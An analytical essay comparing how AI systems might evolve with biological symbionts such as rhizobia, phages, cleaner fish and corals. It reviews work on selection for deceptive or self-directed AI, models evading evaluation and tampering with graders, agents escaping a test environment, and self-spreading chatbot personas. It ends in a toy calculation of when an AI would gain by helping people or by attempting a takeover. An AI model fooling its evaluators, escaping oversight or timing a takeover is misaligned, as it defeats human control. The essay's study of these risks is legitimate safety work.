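| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Selection favors real help only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is smaller, self-direction remains more advantageous. A larger penalty falls too heavily on helpful instances that evaluators misjudge, while instances that fake help or escape avoid it entirely.

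Better evaluation can solve this problem where harsher penalties cannot. If the error rate fell to 5%, the upper limit on the penalty would disappear, and even a complete ban on suspect instances would favour real help. At 30%, no penalty would favour real help. Penalties would also fail if faking took less effort than helping, which seems likely for jobs that are harder to do than to report on convincingly.

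Lo and Zhao cite two cases of AI systems evading evaluation. In one, developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and strong penalties led the models to hide it. In the other, a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Neither case shows that lineages which evade evaluation outgrow the rest.

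Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each design receives. If deceiving evaluators gets a system more computing power than its abilities alone would, selection increases both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. That would remove the reward for charming an evaluator, but a system could do well on the tasks and still be harmful in ways the tasks did not measure. Harris also shows that if there is no limit to how bad a system can be for people, outcomes can be catastrophic even when selection has maximised performance.

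Penalties also work only if enough people can manage without AI. Lo and Zhao assume that staying independent of AI puts people at a disadvantage in normal times and helps them only when AI fails. Selection among people then favours less independence as AI becomes more reliable. In one example, independence reduces a person's offspring by 30%, and at least 40% of people must be independent for penalties to favour helpful AI. With 50 AI generations to each human one, selection would keep everyone independent if AI failed in 1% of its generations, but only about 32% of people if it failed in 0.2%. More reliable AI could therefore leave people less able to control it.

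### After control ends

Help that people have secured through penalties can fade once the penalties stop. If helping reduces the number of copies a system leaves by 5% per generation, and people no longer distinguish between helpful and self-directed systems, the ratio of always-helpful to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI generations, or about one human generation.

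The decline can take much longer if people keep directing restoration towards helpful systems. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, in which the favoured share was between 20% and 48%. During the first human generation after control ended, instances still helped at least 87% of the time on average. Helping took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to fall close to the favoured share. A population of AI systems could therefore look well behaved long after selection had stopped favouring most of its good behaviour.

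These delays also make the model's predictions less reliable. At two generations a year, 600 generations take 300 years, and the cost of helping and the accuracy of targeting are unlikely to stay the same for that long. Most of Lo and Zhao's results describe the behaviour that selection favours under fixed conditions, and their simulations of human and AI populations assume that AI adopts this behaviour immediately. They acknowledge that a slower response could alter the outcome when several conditions change at once.

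AI may also adapt faster than selection among fixed policies allows. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares ordinary selection with two alternatives. In one, systems improve their inherited behaviour by learning and pass the improvements on. In the other, they also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, systems that test their own variants adapt fastest, and those that rely on selection alone adapt slowest. The delays in the main model could then be much shorter, and help that no longer benefited the helper could disappear sooner.

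Lo and Zhao list two omissions among the main model's limitations. No AI in the model foresees the end of its dependence and changes its behaviour in advance, and no developers choose what to train. Real developers may end a lineage for reasons unrelated to how well it replicates. The results apply only if AI systems inherit traits, vary and compete closely enough for selection to work on them, which is a separate question.

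### A model of governance without selection

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) asks whether a society of humans and AI systems can settle into a stable state. Chakraborty proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which both sides benefit and institutions keep the relationship reversible and open to challenge. The model tracks the physical security, trust and social legitimacy of every person and AI system, and how freely each AI can develop.

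With only one variable, x, the model's equation would be

dx/dt = b − (d − w)x − nx³

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, b is support from outside and w is the strength of mutual benefit. The drag d combines natural limits, governance and the penalty for conflict, and n prevents runaway growth. If d is greater than w, there is only one equilibrium, and society reaches it from any starting point. Chakraborty proves the corresponding result for the full model and concludes that governance makes stability easier to achieve, since it adds to d.

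Increasing d also lowers the value of x at which society settles, if b is positive, so a stable society in this model is not necessarily a good one. Chakraborty also assumes that society always changes in the direction that most increases an overall score for coexistence, so the score can never fall. The score combines safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and freedom to develop, and subtracts conflict. In Lo and Zhao's model, by contrast, each lineage spreads according to its own growth, and the result can be disastrous for people.

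Chakraborty ran simulations with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a state in which the relationship persists but brings little benefit. The stability theorem applies only when there is one possible end state, so it does not cover these simulations. The starting level of AI development mattered most. Low to moderate levels usually led to coexistence, and high levels led to domination.

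In a separate comparison, moderate governance produced a coexistence score of 0.991. Removing governance lowered the score to 0.320 and led to domination. Excessive governance prevented domination but produced a score of only 0.352, because it held back useful AI. Society also recovered more slowly from a shock to governance, taking 85 time units compared with at most 7.4 under moderate governance. Chakraborty did not estimate the parameters from real societies, so neither the scores nor the shares of starting points are forecasts.

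The model includes harms that Lo and Zhao leave out, such as loss of trust and political legitimacy. But it has no competing lineages, so it cannot show whether a stable partnership would survive the arrival of an AI that took the benefits and returned less. Chakraborty also notes that the model omits hidden information and deliberate misrepresentation.

Both models suggest that people can control AI too harshly. In Chakraborty's simulations, excessive governance suppresses useful development, and the remedy is to loosen it. In Lo and Zhao's model, severe penalties favor systems that fake or escape, but a government could keep the penalties severe if it made fewer mistakes about which systems deserved them.

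## Whether AI systems evolve as symbionts do

Natural selection requires individuals to differ, offspring to inherit the differences, and some variants to leave more offspring than others. Rhizobia and *Wolbachia* meet these conditions. Lo and Zhao assume that AI systems meet them too, as does Mohseni in analyzing less aligned variants. If that assumption is wrong, we can learn little about AI from experiments on evolving symbionts, and the comparison has to rest on systems that change their own behavior.

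In a loose sense, AI already meets the conditions for natural selection. Developers train many models, and users adapt them with their own instructions. New models often reuse the weights, code or training data of earlier ones, and popular models get more copies and more successors. But recipes also meet these conditions, since cooks alter them, pass them on and drop the ones they dislike, so meeting the conditions is not enough reason to expect exploitation. The harder question is which traits help an AI system get copied, and who or what decides which systems are copied.

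### The case that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and among militaries will shape how AI systems evolve. He imagines companies giving AI agents broad goals along with constraints. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to earn more, and rivals copy it. Companies also stop checking their agents' work, because checking is slow and the agents go months without a mistake. Agents that are hard to switch off last longer. Once AI systems design their successors, thousands of generations could pass before people notice a problem.

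Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not anyone designed them to. Careful developers would not prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

As with cheating rhizobia, the extra options help an agent only if the penalties for using them are small. In Hendrycks's story, the agent is willing to risk getting caught when the fines don't exceed the profits, so the argument depends on weak enforcement as well as competition.

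In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a more conditional argument in *Evolvable AI*, whose abstract appears in The Living Library. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems copy themselves in an open environment and those that do it best become common. They warn that selection in the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

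Their evidence includes experiments with digital organisms. In Tierra, a program that the ecologist Thomas Ray began running in 1990, short pieces of code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some soon lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instructions instead. These parasites were a little over half the length of the original organism, so they took less time to copy. Nobody had designed them, and the code had no goals or intelligence.

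### The case that people are breeding AI

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks with a similar distinction in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They agree that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it reproduced without human supervision, which they call "going feral", but they think today's AI is domesticated. In a popular version of the argument on the website Human Progress, domestication means control over reproduction. Dogs are mostly gentle because people stopped aggressive ones from breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated, since many choose their own mates.

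In July 2026 PNAS published *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry's reply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, his longer version of the reply, examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, which Müller and his colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem. The agents vary and inherit changes, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

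Müller and his colleagues objected that breeders usually select animals and crops for traits such as fur colour or sugar content, which don't make them harder or easier to control, whereas people select AI for intelligence, which could close the intelligence gap that lets them control it. Boudry answers that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. The example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard, while an agent with internet access and a bank account has more ways to use its ability against its owner.

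Another objection was that nobody controls reproduction centrally when anyone can download and modify a model. Boudry replies that farmers and dog owners bred animals without a central plan, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction. Some will breed for addictive or malicious behaviour, but Boudry attributes the resulting harm to human intentions rather than blind selection.

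That distinction matters more for deciding whom to blame than for predicting what evolves, because selection favours whatever gets a system copied, whether or not the person copying it has a purpose. A legume has no purposes, yet it does much of what a breeder does when it feeds its productive nodules. Domestication, in this sense, is an unusually effective form of host sanctions. Like other sanctions, it fails when poor help goes unnoticed or can't be traced to the system responsible.

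Boudry expects feral AI to appear eventually, by accident or through malice, but doubts that it would end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites fits an AI that needs people, but it is less reassuring about a feral AI that needed only electricity and computers, because that AI would be a competitor. Boudry mentions one such case, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but argues that feral AI would face capable domesticated AI as well as people.

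A reader of the essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and behave much more like pets than like wolves, because they inherit the traits breeders selected. An escaped AI might likewise keep its trained helpfulness for a while. How long would depend on how quickly it changed and how much being helpful slowed its spread.

### The rejoinder

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI becomes more complex, people can judge it only by its behaviour, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also see a trade-off between how useful a system is and how well people can control it. On escape, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which systems broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not produce these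 abilities, but argue that the abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that judging AI by its surface is "not without risk", but adds that dog breeders judged dogs this way for millennia without understanding genetics. The essay disputes the claims about deception more firmly. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds, and the genes for those wings spread because the deception works. Boudry argues that a deployed chatbot's future copies do not depend on whether anyone believes its false statements, and that it is only reproducing the kind of text people write when it makes them.

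Boudry is right that selection for deception requires a link between deception and copying. But that link can exist even if the chatbot has no interest in the outcome. As in Harris's model, deception can spread if it brings a system more resources or successors, for example when false reassurance raises the user ratings that a developer trains on. Whether that happens depends on how well developers detect the falsehood, and Müller and his colleagues doubt their ability to do so.

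The claim about escape gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that a system can escape even if none of its ancestors survived by escaping. One commenter on Boudry's essay concludes that the boundary between domesticated and feral has collapsed, but the incident does not show competing lineages reproducing outside human control. In biology, the ability to infect usually evolves through many generations of infection, whereas AI could acquire an equivalent ability from general training and only then begin to evolve outside human control.

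An AI system might also evolve without relying on random mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and his colleagues suggest a language model could work out what it needs to replicate, then find and add the code. The article compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from other bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. If so, estimates of how fast AI evolves that assume random mutation would be too low.

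To make the distinction between breeding and open competition easier to apply, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five things to check in an AI deployment:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories, code or other changes persist in later instances
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting its instructions
- whether some variants do better than others, through test scores, sales or avoiding removal
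- whether it has access to outside resources, such as cloud computers

By this list, the Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but only inside an environment its makers control. An agent that escapes and copies itself has reproduction and access, but may have no inherited variation for selection to act on. Rana and Singh would require developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and modified models, and would forbid agents from obtaining cloud computing on their own. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about how close the danger is than about what to do first.

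### Breeding for what the breeder can see

Even breeders with complete control over reproduction get only the traits they select for, plus whatever comes with those traits. Breeders of bulldogs wanted flat faces and also got dogs that struggle to breathe. An AI developer wants real helpfulness but has to select on something measurable, such as test scores or users' ratings.

Selecting models on test results cannot remove a fault that almost never appears in the tests. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, and a developer would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the same model had a million conversations a day, it would fail in about 100 of them.

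Common faults can also spread if they accompany a trait the breeder rewards. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed this with populations of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that used a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

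One market charged agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged nothing for wrong answers but one unit for each token (a fragment of text) that an agent wrote. At first, the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market. In a third set of populations, there were no payments, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

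| What the market charged for | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Nothing (random replacement) | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens nearly destroyed accuracy, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. The model is more accurate when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for less accurate ones. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of this market's ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

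No agent could have planned this, because the agents had no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory. The model that reworded the prompts had no information about the rules either. Random rewording tended to raise accuracy, though not by a statistically significant amount, so selection in the token market probably had to overcome that tendency.

The experiment supports each side of the dispute on a different point. Selection can change AI behaviour within 25 rounds without any change to the underlying model, as Hendrycks would expect. But the researchers set up the reproduction themselves, so the result does not show that ordinary markets select this strongly. When the market penalised wrong answers, selection produced accurate agents, which supports Boudry's point about breeding. The bad outcome required customers who paid for answers without checking them. Customers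 are unlikely to do this for arithmetic, but more likely to do it for medical reassurance or investment advice, where they may not find out for years whether the answer was good.

A more powerful search for better variants doesn't fix a badly chosen measure. In the model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, members of a lineage choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. If an action succeeds with probability p, the lineage grows fastest when a share p of its members choose it. A lineage in which a share f choose it loses

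p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in growth per generation. Suppose the right share is 80%, but the evaluator that guides the search is set to 60%. The lineage then approaches 60%, scoring better and better with the evaluator, and ends up growing about 9% less per generation than it could. If it tests more variants, it only reaches the wrong share sooner.

Natural selection can eventually correct this error, because lineages with the wrong share grow more slowly. In the model, the right share is the one that makes the lineage grow fastest. But if an evaluator misjudges what is good for people, an AI system that satisfies the evaluator may still grow well, and in that case selection would not correct the misjudgment.

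### Chatbot personas that spread

Some cases from 2025 offer a rough test of whether ideas from parasitology can predict anything about AI. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described chatbot characters that seemed to recruit their users. In a typical case, a ChatGPT user announced on Reddit that their AI had "awakened", then began posting long manifestos it had written. Many were about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, so Lopez called the characters Spiral Personas.

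Users and personas often called themselves a "dyad". Many of them spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", files describing one persona in enough detail to revive it in a new conversation or on a different company's model. Some manifestos were meant to get into the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half produced the intended kind of persona.

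Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. The great majority began with GPT-4o. The timing suggested that an update on 27 March was a cause, and users also credited a feature released on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats. The people most often affected used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, or were interested in mysticism. Few cases involved psychosis. Lopez judged most of the relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs, but considered some benign.

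These data are anecdotal. Lopez read hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, which excluded people who never posted in public. The work had no comparison group and no measure of how users would have fared without the chatbot, so it cannot show parasitism in the biological sense. A commenter objected that users who believe they are helping a suffering being are acting from misguided altruism, which is not much like infection. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite when its host is willing. That is correct as biology, but showing that the users were harmed would still require evidence.

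### Predicting harm from the route

In early 2026, Raymond Douglas tried to derive predictions from the parasite label in *Persona Parasitology*. Douglas argued that the pattern of text and ideas that produces a persona is what reproduces, and that the persona is closer to a symptom. A sincerely friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that harms people as it spreads. On this account, patterns that depend on a healthy user should be less harmful than those that don't.

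| How the pattern spreads | What it needs from the user | Harm that Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To keep coming back for weeks or months | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Public posts and online groups | To stay well enough to post and persuade | Higher |
| Text that enters training data | To upload it once | Can be the highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No selection against harming people |

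The predictions follow transmission theory only in part. A private relationship that never leads to another user's persona resembles inheritance rather than spread to new hosts, because the user carries the pattern from one conversation or model to the next. For harm to evolve on the other routes, it would have to help the pattern spread, or at least not hinder it. Douglas notes that a dramatic breakdown might help by attracting attention, whereas a visibly unwell person may persuade fewer people. As with parasites that survive outside their hosts, a pattern's ability to tolerate more harm to its host does not mean that more harm will evolve.

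Douglas did make predictions that would count against the idea if they failed. Douglas predicted that distinct strains should appear within about a year, some suited to private relationships and others to particular websites. Personas that still looked uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection, and the comparison with parasites would be less useful if single personas spread by many routes at once. Features that help a pattern spread, such as asking for continuity or campaigning for AI rights, should last longer than decorative ones such as spirals. If companies tried to suppress the personas, subtler versions should appear within months.

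### Selection or training

The strains have had little chance to appear. Lopez saw the phenomenon subside in August 2025, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although the model returned within days and some new cases followed. A commenter on Douglas's post reports that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers after OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o, but this is an impression, not a count. If it is right, Douglas's test has lost most of its subjects, and Douglas had already warned that a small phenomenon would go through too few generations to show much differentiation.

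The same commenter thinks that selection among personas never explained much. Training that rewarded engagement could have taught GPT-4o to produce vaguely spiritual text for users who responded well to it. The seeds and secret messages would then play no real part in spreading the personas, and similar personas would appear wherever similar people used the same model. Another commenter argues that training adjusts a model's weights directly, without reproduction, and that the weights are copied without errors, so selection has no variation to act on.

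A little arithmetic shows what separates the two explanations. Suppose s cases a month start on their own and each case leads to R others, with R below one. The total number of new cases settles at

s / (1 − R)

per month. If R is 0.2, four out of five cases start without any contact with another persona. Removing the model that produces them ends the outbreak quickly, since the remaining cases lead to a fifth as many, and those to a fifth as many again. If R were above one on other models, the personas would have kept spreading without GPT-4o.

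The reported decline therefore suggests that R was below one once GPT-4o was gone. Lopez also observed that GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced these personas unprompted, and that users were upset to find insights they thought were theirs in other people's chats, which suggests that many cases arose independently. The decline is still compatible with some spread, because a parasite adapted to a single host species also disappears when that species does. But the evidence favours training as the main cause, with some copying as well.

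Selection could still have acted on the seeds, the part that people copied. Users tested seeds and shared the ones that worked, so effective seeds would have become more common. Douglas compares this to human culture, in which people deliberately improve their customs but also keep many that work for reasons nobody understands. To measure how much selection contributed, a researcher would need dated seeds, records of who copied each seed from whom, and a count of the new personas it produced. No one has assembled such records, so these cases can't yet confirm or refute a theory that predicts harm from the route of spread.

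### Merging into one individual

So far, the argument has treated people and AI as separate parties. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises a proposal by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that growing dependence could turn the two into an integrated unit on which selection acts as a whole. The best-known precedent is the union of two microbes that produced the first cells with mitochondria. Rainey and Hochberg suggest that people could become components of an entity that AI coordinates.

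Dependence alone would not be enough. As Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the combination itself would have to reproduce and pass on its traits. Rainey describes three routes by which AI might become involved in such a change:

- AI systems that do not reproduce could last for generations and shape which human groups do well. This would change human evolution without creating a new individual.
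- AI lineages that do reproduce could form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their host.
- AI could become something that children reliably receive from their parents as part of growing up, so that families with different AI had different prospects.

Current AI is closest to the first route. Children do not inherit their parents' chatbot in any lasting sense, because companies replace models every few months and a child can use the same model as millions of strangers. A lasting partnership would need people and their AI to stay together long enough for their reproduction to become linked.

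The personas were at most a very early version of such a partnership. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the possibility that pairs of people and AI could become a unit of selection under pressures "increasingly opaque to human values". Lopez's dyads produced text that prompted other people to form dyads, which is a crude form of reproduction. But many dyads broke up within months, and each user could return to their old interests without the persona.

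If people and AI merged, and the AI could reproduce only through the people it lived with, it would be like a symbiont passed only from parent to offspring. Variants that killed those people or left them childless would disappear. This protection would weaken if the AI could also copy itself to new machines.

Even a complete merger would protect people's reproduction more than their interests. Rainey notes that in earlier transitions the parts gave up much of their autonomy as their reproductive fates became tied to the whole. Cells control their mitochondria, for example, and damaged cells in an animal's body often destroy themselves, which benefits the animal but not the cell. Selection on a combined human and AI individual would favour whatever helped that individual reproduce, so it might preserve human judgement and freedom if they were useful, or reduce them if they got in the way.

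Merging does not end conflict between the parts either. In many plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds but not pollen, and some carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen. Parts made within a lineage can also break away from it. Rainey's example is transmissible cancer, in which an animal's own cells become a separate lineage that infects other animals, as in the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. AI is likewise something people have made, and growing closer to it would not by itself determine whether it became part of us or a parasite.

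People who wanted a merger to serve their interests would therefore need to keep some control over its terms, including the ability to replace the AI or live without it. Growing dependence tends to weaken those abilities. A merger could remove the AI's reason to abandon people while leaving them less able to object to how it treated them.

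## Partners that change behaviour when conditions change

Many arguments about AI betrayal involve a single system that helps people only while doing so serves its goals. Biologists have studied several partners that switch in this way, and can trigger the switch in some of them.

### Viruses that kill a damaged host

Temperate phages, such as the phage lambda used in the epidemic experiments, can lie dormant inside a bacterium and pass to its offspring. *Quorum sensing across bacterial and viral domains* describes how a dormant phage can later start multiplying, which kills the cell. Until then it often protects its host, because the protein that keeps it dormant also shuts down related phages that enter the cell.

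Damage to the host's DNA usually ends the phage's dormancy by setting off the SOS response, the cell's emergency repair programme. A badly damaged cell may soon die, and the phage would be lost with it, so the phage loses little by killing the cell first.

Whether a phage gains by bursting its damaged host cell depends on how many uninfected cells are nearby. Suppose bursting releases 100 phages, and the cell would have a 10% chance of surviving if the phage stayed. If each released phage has a 5% chance of infecting a new cell, bursting leads to five infections on average, compared with 0.1 from staying. If nearly all the neighbouring cells already carry the phage and are immune, the chance might be only 0.05%. Bursting then leads to 0.05 infections on average, so staying is better even though the cell is damaged.

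Some phages of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* use a chemical signal, called arbitrium, that tracks the supply of hosts. During an infection, the phage's genes make a short protein that leaves the cell. Enzymes outside trim it to six amino acids, and neighbouring cells take it in. Early in an outbreak, when the signal is weak, a phage protein called AimR switches on a gene that promotes bursting of the host cell. As infections mount and uninfected cells run low, the signal builds up, binds to AimR and stops it from working, so later infections tend to go dormant.

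Brady, Quiles-Puchalt and colleagues (2021), in *The arbitrium system controls prophage induction*, tested whether the same system affects phages that are already dormant. They damaged the bacteria's DNA with the drug mitomycin C and counted the phages released. Deleting the gene for AimR cut the output of one phage, phi3T, about 10,000-fold. But extra AimR did not activate a related phage, SPβ, in undamaged cells. DNA damage therefore starts the switch out of dormancy, and AimR is needed to complete it. When the researchers deleted the gene for the signal from SPβ, more of the bacteria burst, which suggests that the signal normally spares some hosts.

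Brady and colleagues also let SPβ phages without AimR evolve in the laboratory. Some acquired mutations in another gene that made them behave almost exactly like the original phage. The researchers concluded that phages can do without the signal in the laboratory but probably benefit from it in nature, where the supply of hosts varies more. An experiment under only one set of conditions can easily miss what a conditional strategy does.

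### Cleaner fish and clients that cannot leave

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off the skin of other fish, known as clients. It may do this 2,000 times a day. It prefers the mucus that protects the client's skin, but eating it counts as cheating. Clients often swim away when a cleaner bites them.

*What makes a cleaner a cleaner?* (Gingins, 2016) reports an experiment on whether the threat of clients leaving is enough to keep cleaners honest. The researchers replaced clients with plastic plates, each holding three pieces of prawn and three of a less attractive mixture of prawn and fish flakes. Eating the mixture stood for eating parasites, and eating prawn stood for cheating. As soon as a cleaner ate a piece of prawn, the experimenter pulled the plate away. This took under a second for one plate and two or three seconds for the other, long enough for the cleaner to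 snatch more food. The researchers also varied the temptation to cheat by making the mixture 10% or 50% flakes. Each of the 16 cleaners had 28 trials.

A cleaner that ate at random would take an average of 0.75 pieces of the mixture before its first prawn. The table shows how the cleaners compared with that figure.

| | Plate leaves quickly | Plate leaves slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Low temptation (10% flakes) | More of the mixture than chance | More of the mixture than chance |
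| High temptation (50% flakes) | No different from chance | Less of the mixture than chance |

The cleaners exploited the plate only when cheating was tempting and the plate was slow to leave. Temptation mattered more than speed. When temptation was low, the cleaners fed cooperatively even from the slow plate, so a client that cannot easily get away will not necessarily be cheated. Fourteen fish of a related species that does not live by cleaning ate their preferred food first in every condition, so not every hungry wrasse would learn to adjust to the client's power to leave in a few dozen trials.

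### Cleaner fish that are being watched

Clients waiting their turn can see how a cleaner treats the client before them. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter gave 24 cleaners two plates at once. For half the fish, eating prawn from one plate made both plates disappear, as if a second client had seen the cheating and left. For the other half, eating prawn removed only the plate it came from. Cleaners in the first group ate only the permitted flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 trials out of 20, compared with 1.5 in the second group. They had practised beforehand, so the result shows that cleaners can learn to behave better when cheating would drive away the next client, although they still cheated in most trials.

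A later experiment tested whether cleaners respond to what a partner can see. Cleaners often work in pairs, and the larger male chases the female if she cheats, because cheating drives away the client they are both feeding on. In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021) put 12 males behind either a clear or an opaque partition while their females fed from a plate. The females ate an average of 4.5 permitted items before cheating when the male could see them, and 3.6 when he could not. The difference was larger in females whose partners punished more.

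The opaque partition also hid the male from the female, so she may have been reacting to his absence rather than to what he could see. In a second test, the females chose whether to feed behind a clear barrier or an opaque one. When the male was visible, they favoured the opaque barrier in the first 12 trials but the clear one in the next 12. Males had been more likely to punish females that fed out of sight, perhaps because something in the females' behaviour gave them away, so the females may have learned to stop hiding.

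Some cleaners stroke small clients with their fins to draw in larger clients, which they then bite, according to Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*. The researchers injected cleaners with the stress hormone cortisol, which mimics a need for energy. The effect depended on where the fish had lived. Cleaners from a crowded reef, where bystanders are common, stroked small clients more and bit large clients more than small ones. Cleaners from a sparse reef simply cheated more, especially on small clients. The study compared only two reefs. Also, the cleaners from the crowded reef mainly bit small clients less, so it isn't clear that large clients lost anything.

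Cleaners also behave better towards clients they are likely to meet again. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* compares the cleaner wrasse, which stays in one place, with a roving relative, *Labroides bicolor*, which may never meet the same client twice. *L. bicolor* cheats more often overall, but it cheats less in the core of its range, where repeat encounters are more likely.

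### Corals under heat

Reef corals depend on algae that live in their tissues. *Heat‐Evolved Microalgae (Symbiodiniaceae) Are Stable Symbionts and Influence Thermal Tolerance* notes that under normal conditions a coral receives more than 90% of the carbon its algae fix, after the algae have met their own needs. This supply can shrink in hot water. *Heterotrophy promotes the re-establishment of photosynthate translocation in a symbiotic coral* reports that heat-stressed algae in the coral *Stylophora pistillata* kept a larger fraction of the carbon they fixed. The corals had to draw on their own reserves, and their skeletons grew more slowly.

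The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Exploring mechanisms that affect coral cooperation* describes a test that raised the temperature by 4 °C over five days and held it there for another 12. On the second and fourth days, the algae were passing on no less carbon than before and had not become more numerous. An earlier experiment that found more parasitic algae warmed its corals by 5 °C, which might explain the disagreement, as might differences in nutrients or timing.

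A coral's response to heat also depends on the type of alga it hosts. In *Lineage-specific symbionts mediate differential coral responses to thermal stress*, corals of one species hosted either *Cladocopium* or *Durusdinium* algae. In the heat, the *Cladocopium* algae passed on less carbon and their corals bleached, while corals with *Durusdinium* showed no sign of bleaching. The corals with *Cladocopium* had grown faster at normal temperatures, so choosing a partner by its record in good conditions would have meant choosing the one that failed under stress.

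It is unclear whether algae that keep more carbon are exploiting the coral, because heat also damages their photosynthetic machinery and may leave them with little carbon to spare. A rival explanation of bleaching is that the damaged algae leak toxic forms of oxygen into the coral's cells. Corals are therefore weaker evidence than phages for a switch from helping to exploiting, although the host loses food either way.

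### What planning adds

A phage's switch suits conditions that its ancestors met many times. *Repeated outbreaks drive the evolution of bacteriophage communication* presents a mathematical model in which repeated outbreaks lead signals like arbitrium to evolve. The phage responds only to the current signal, so it cannot respond to a shortage of hosts before it begins, or protect a bacterium today to be better placed to kill it next month.

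Cleaner fish are more flexible because they learn, but only from thousands of encounters with clients. An AI that plans can act in a situation that neither it nor any ancestor has met, if it can predict what would follow. It can also help people in order to reach a position where it no longer needs to help them. People might respond to its help by giving it more computing power, wider access or less supervision, and each of these would make a later attempt to take control more likely to succeed.

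Planning also makes the trigger harder to find. Brady and colleagues could activate a dormant phage with mitomycin C because the drug causes the same damage that activates it in nature. A planning AI's trigger is a belief about its prospects, so an evaluator who stages an opportunity to take control learns how the AI would use a real one only if the AI believes the staged one is real.

### A toy example of timing

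The following numbers are invented. Suppose an AI gets 10 units of whatever it values for each year that it helps people. A successful takeover would be worth 1,000, and a failed one nothing, because people would shut the AI down. It discounts by 5% a year, so a takeover next year is worth only 950 to it today. If p is its chance of success now and r its chance next year, the two options are worth

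acting now: 1,000p

helping for a year, then acting: 10 + 950r

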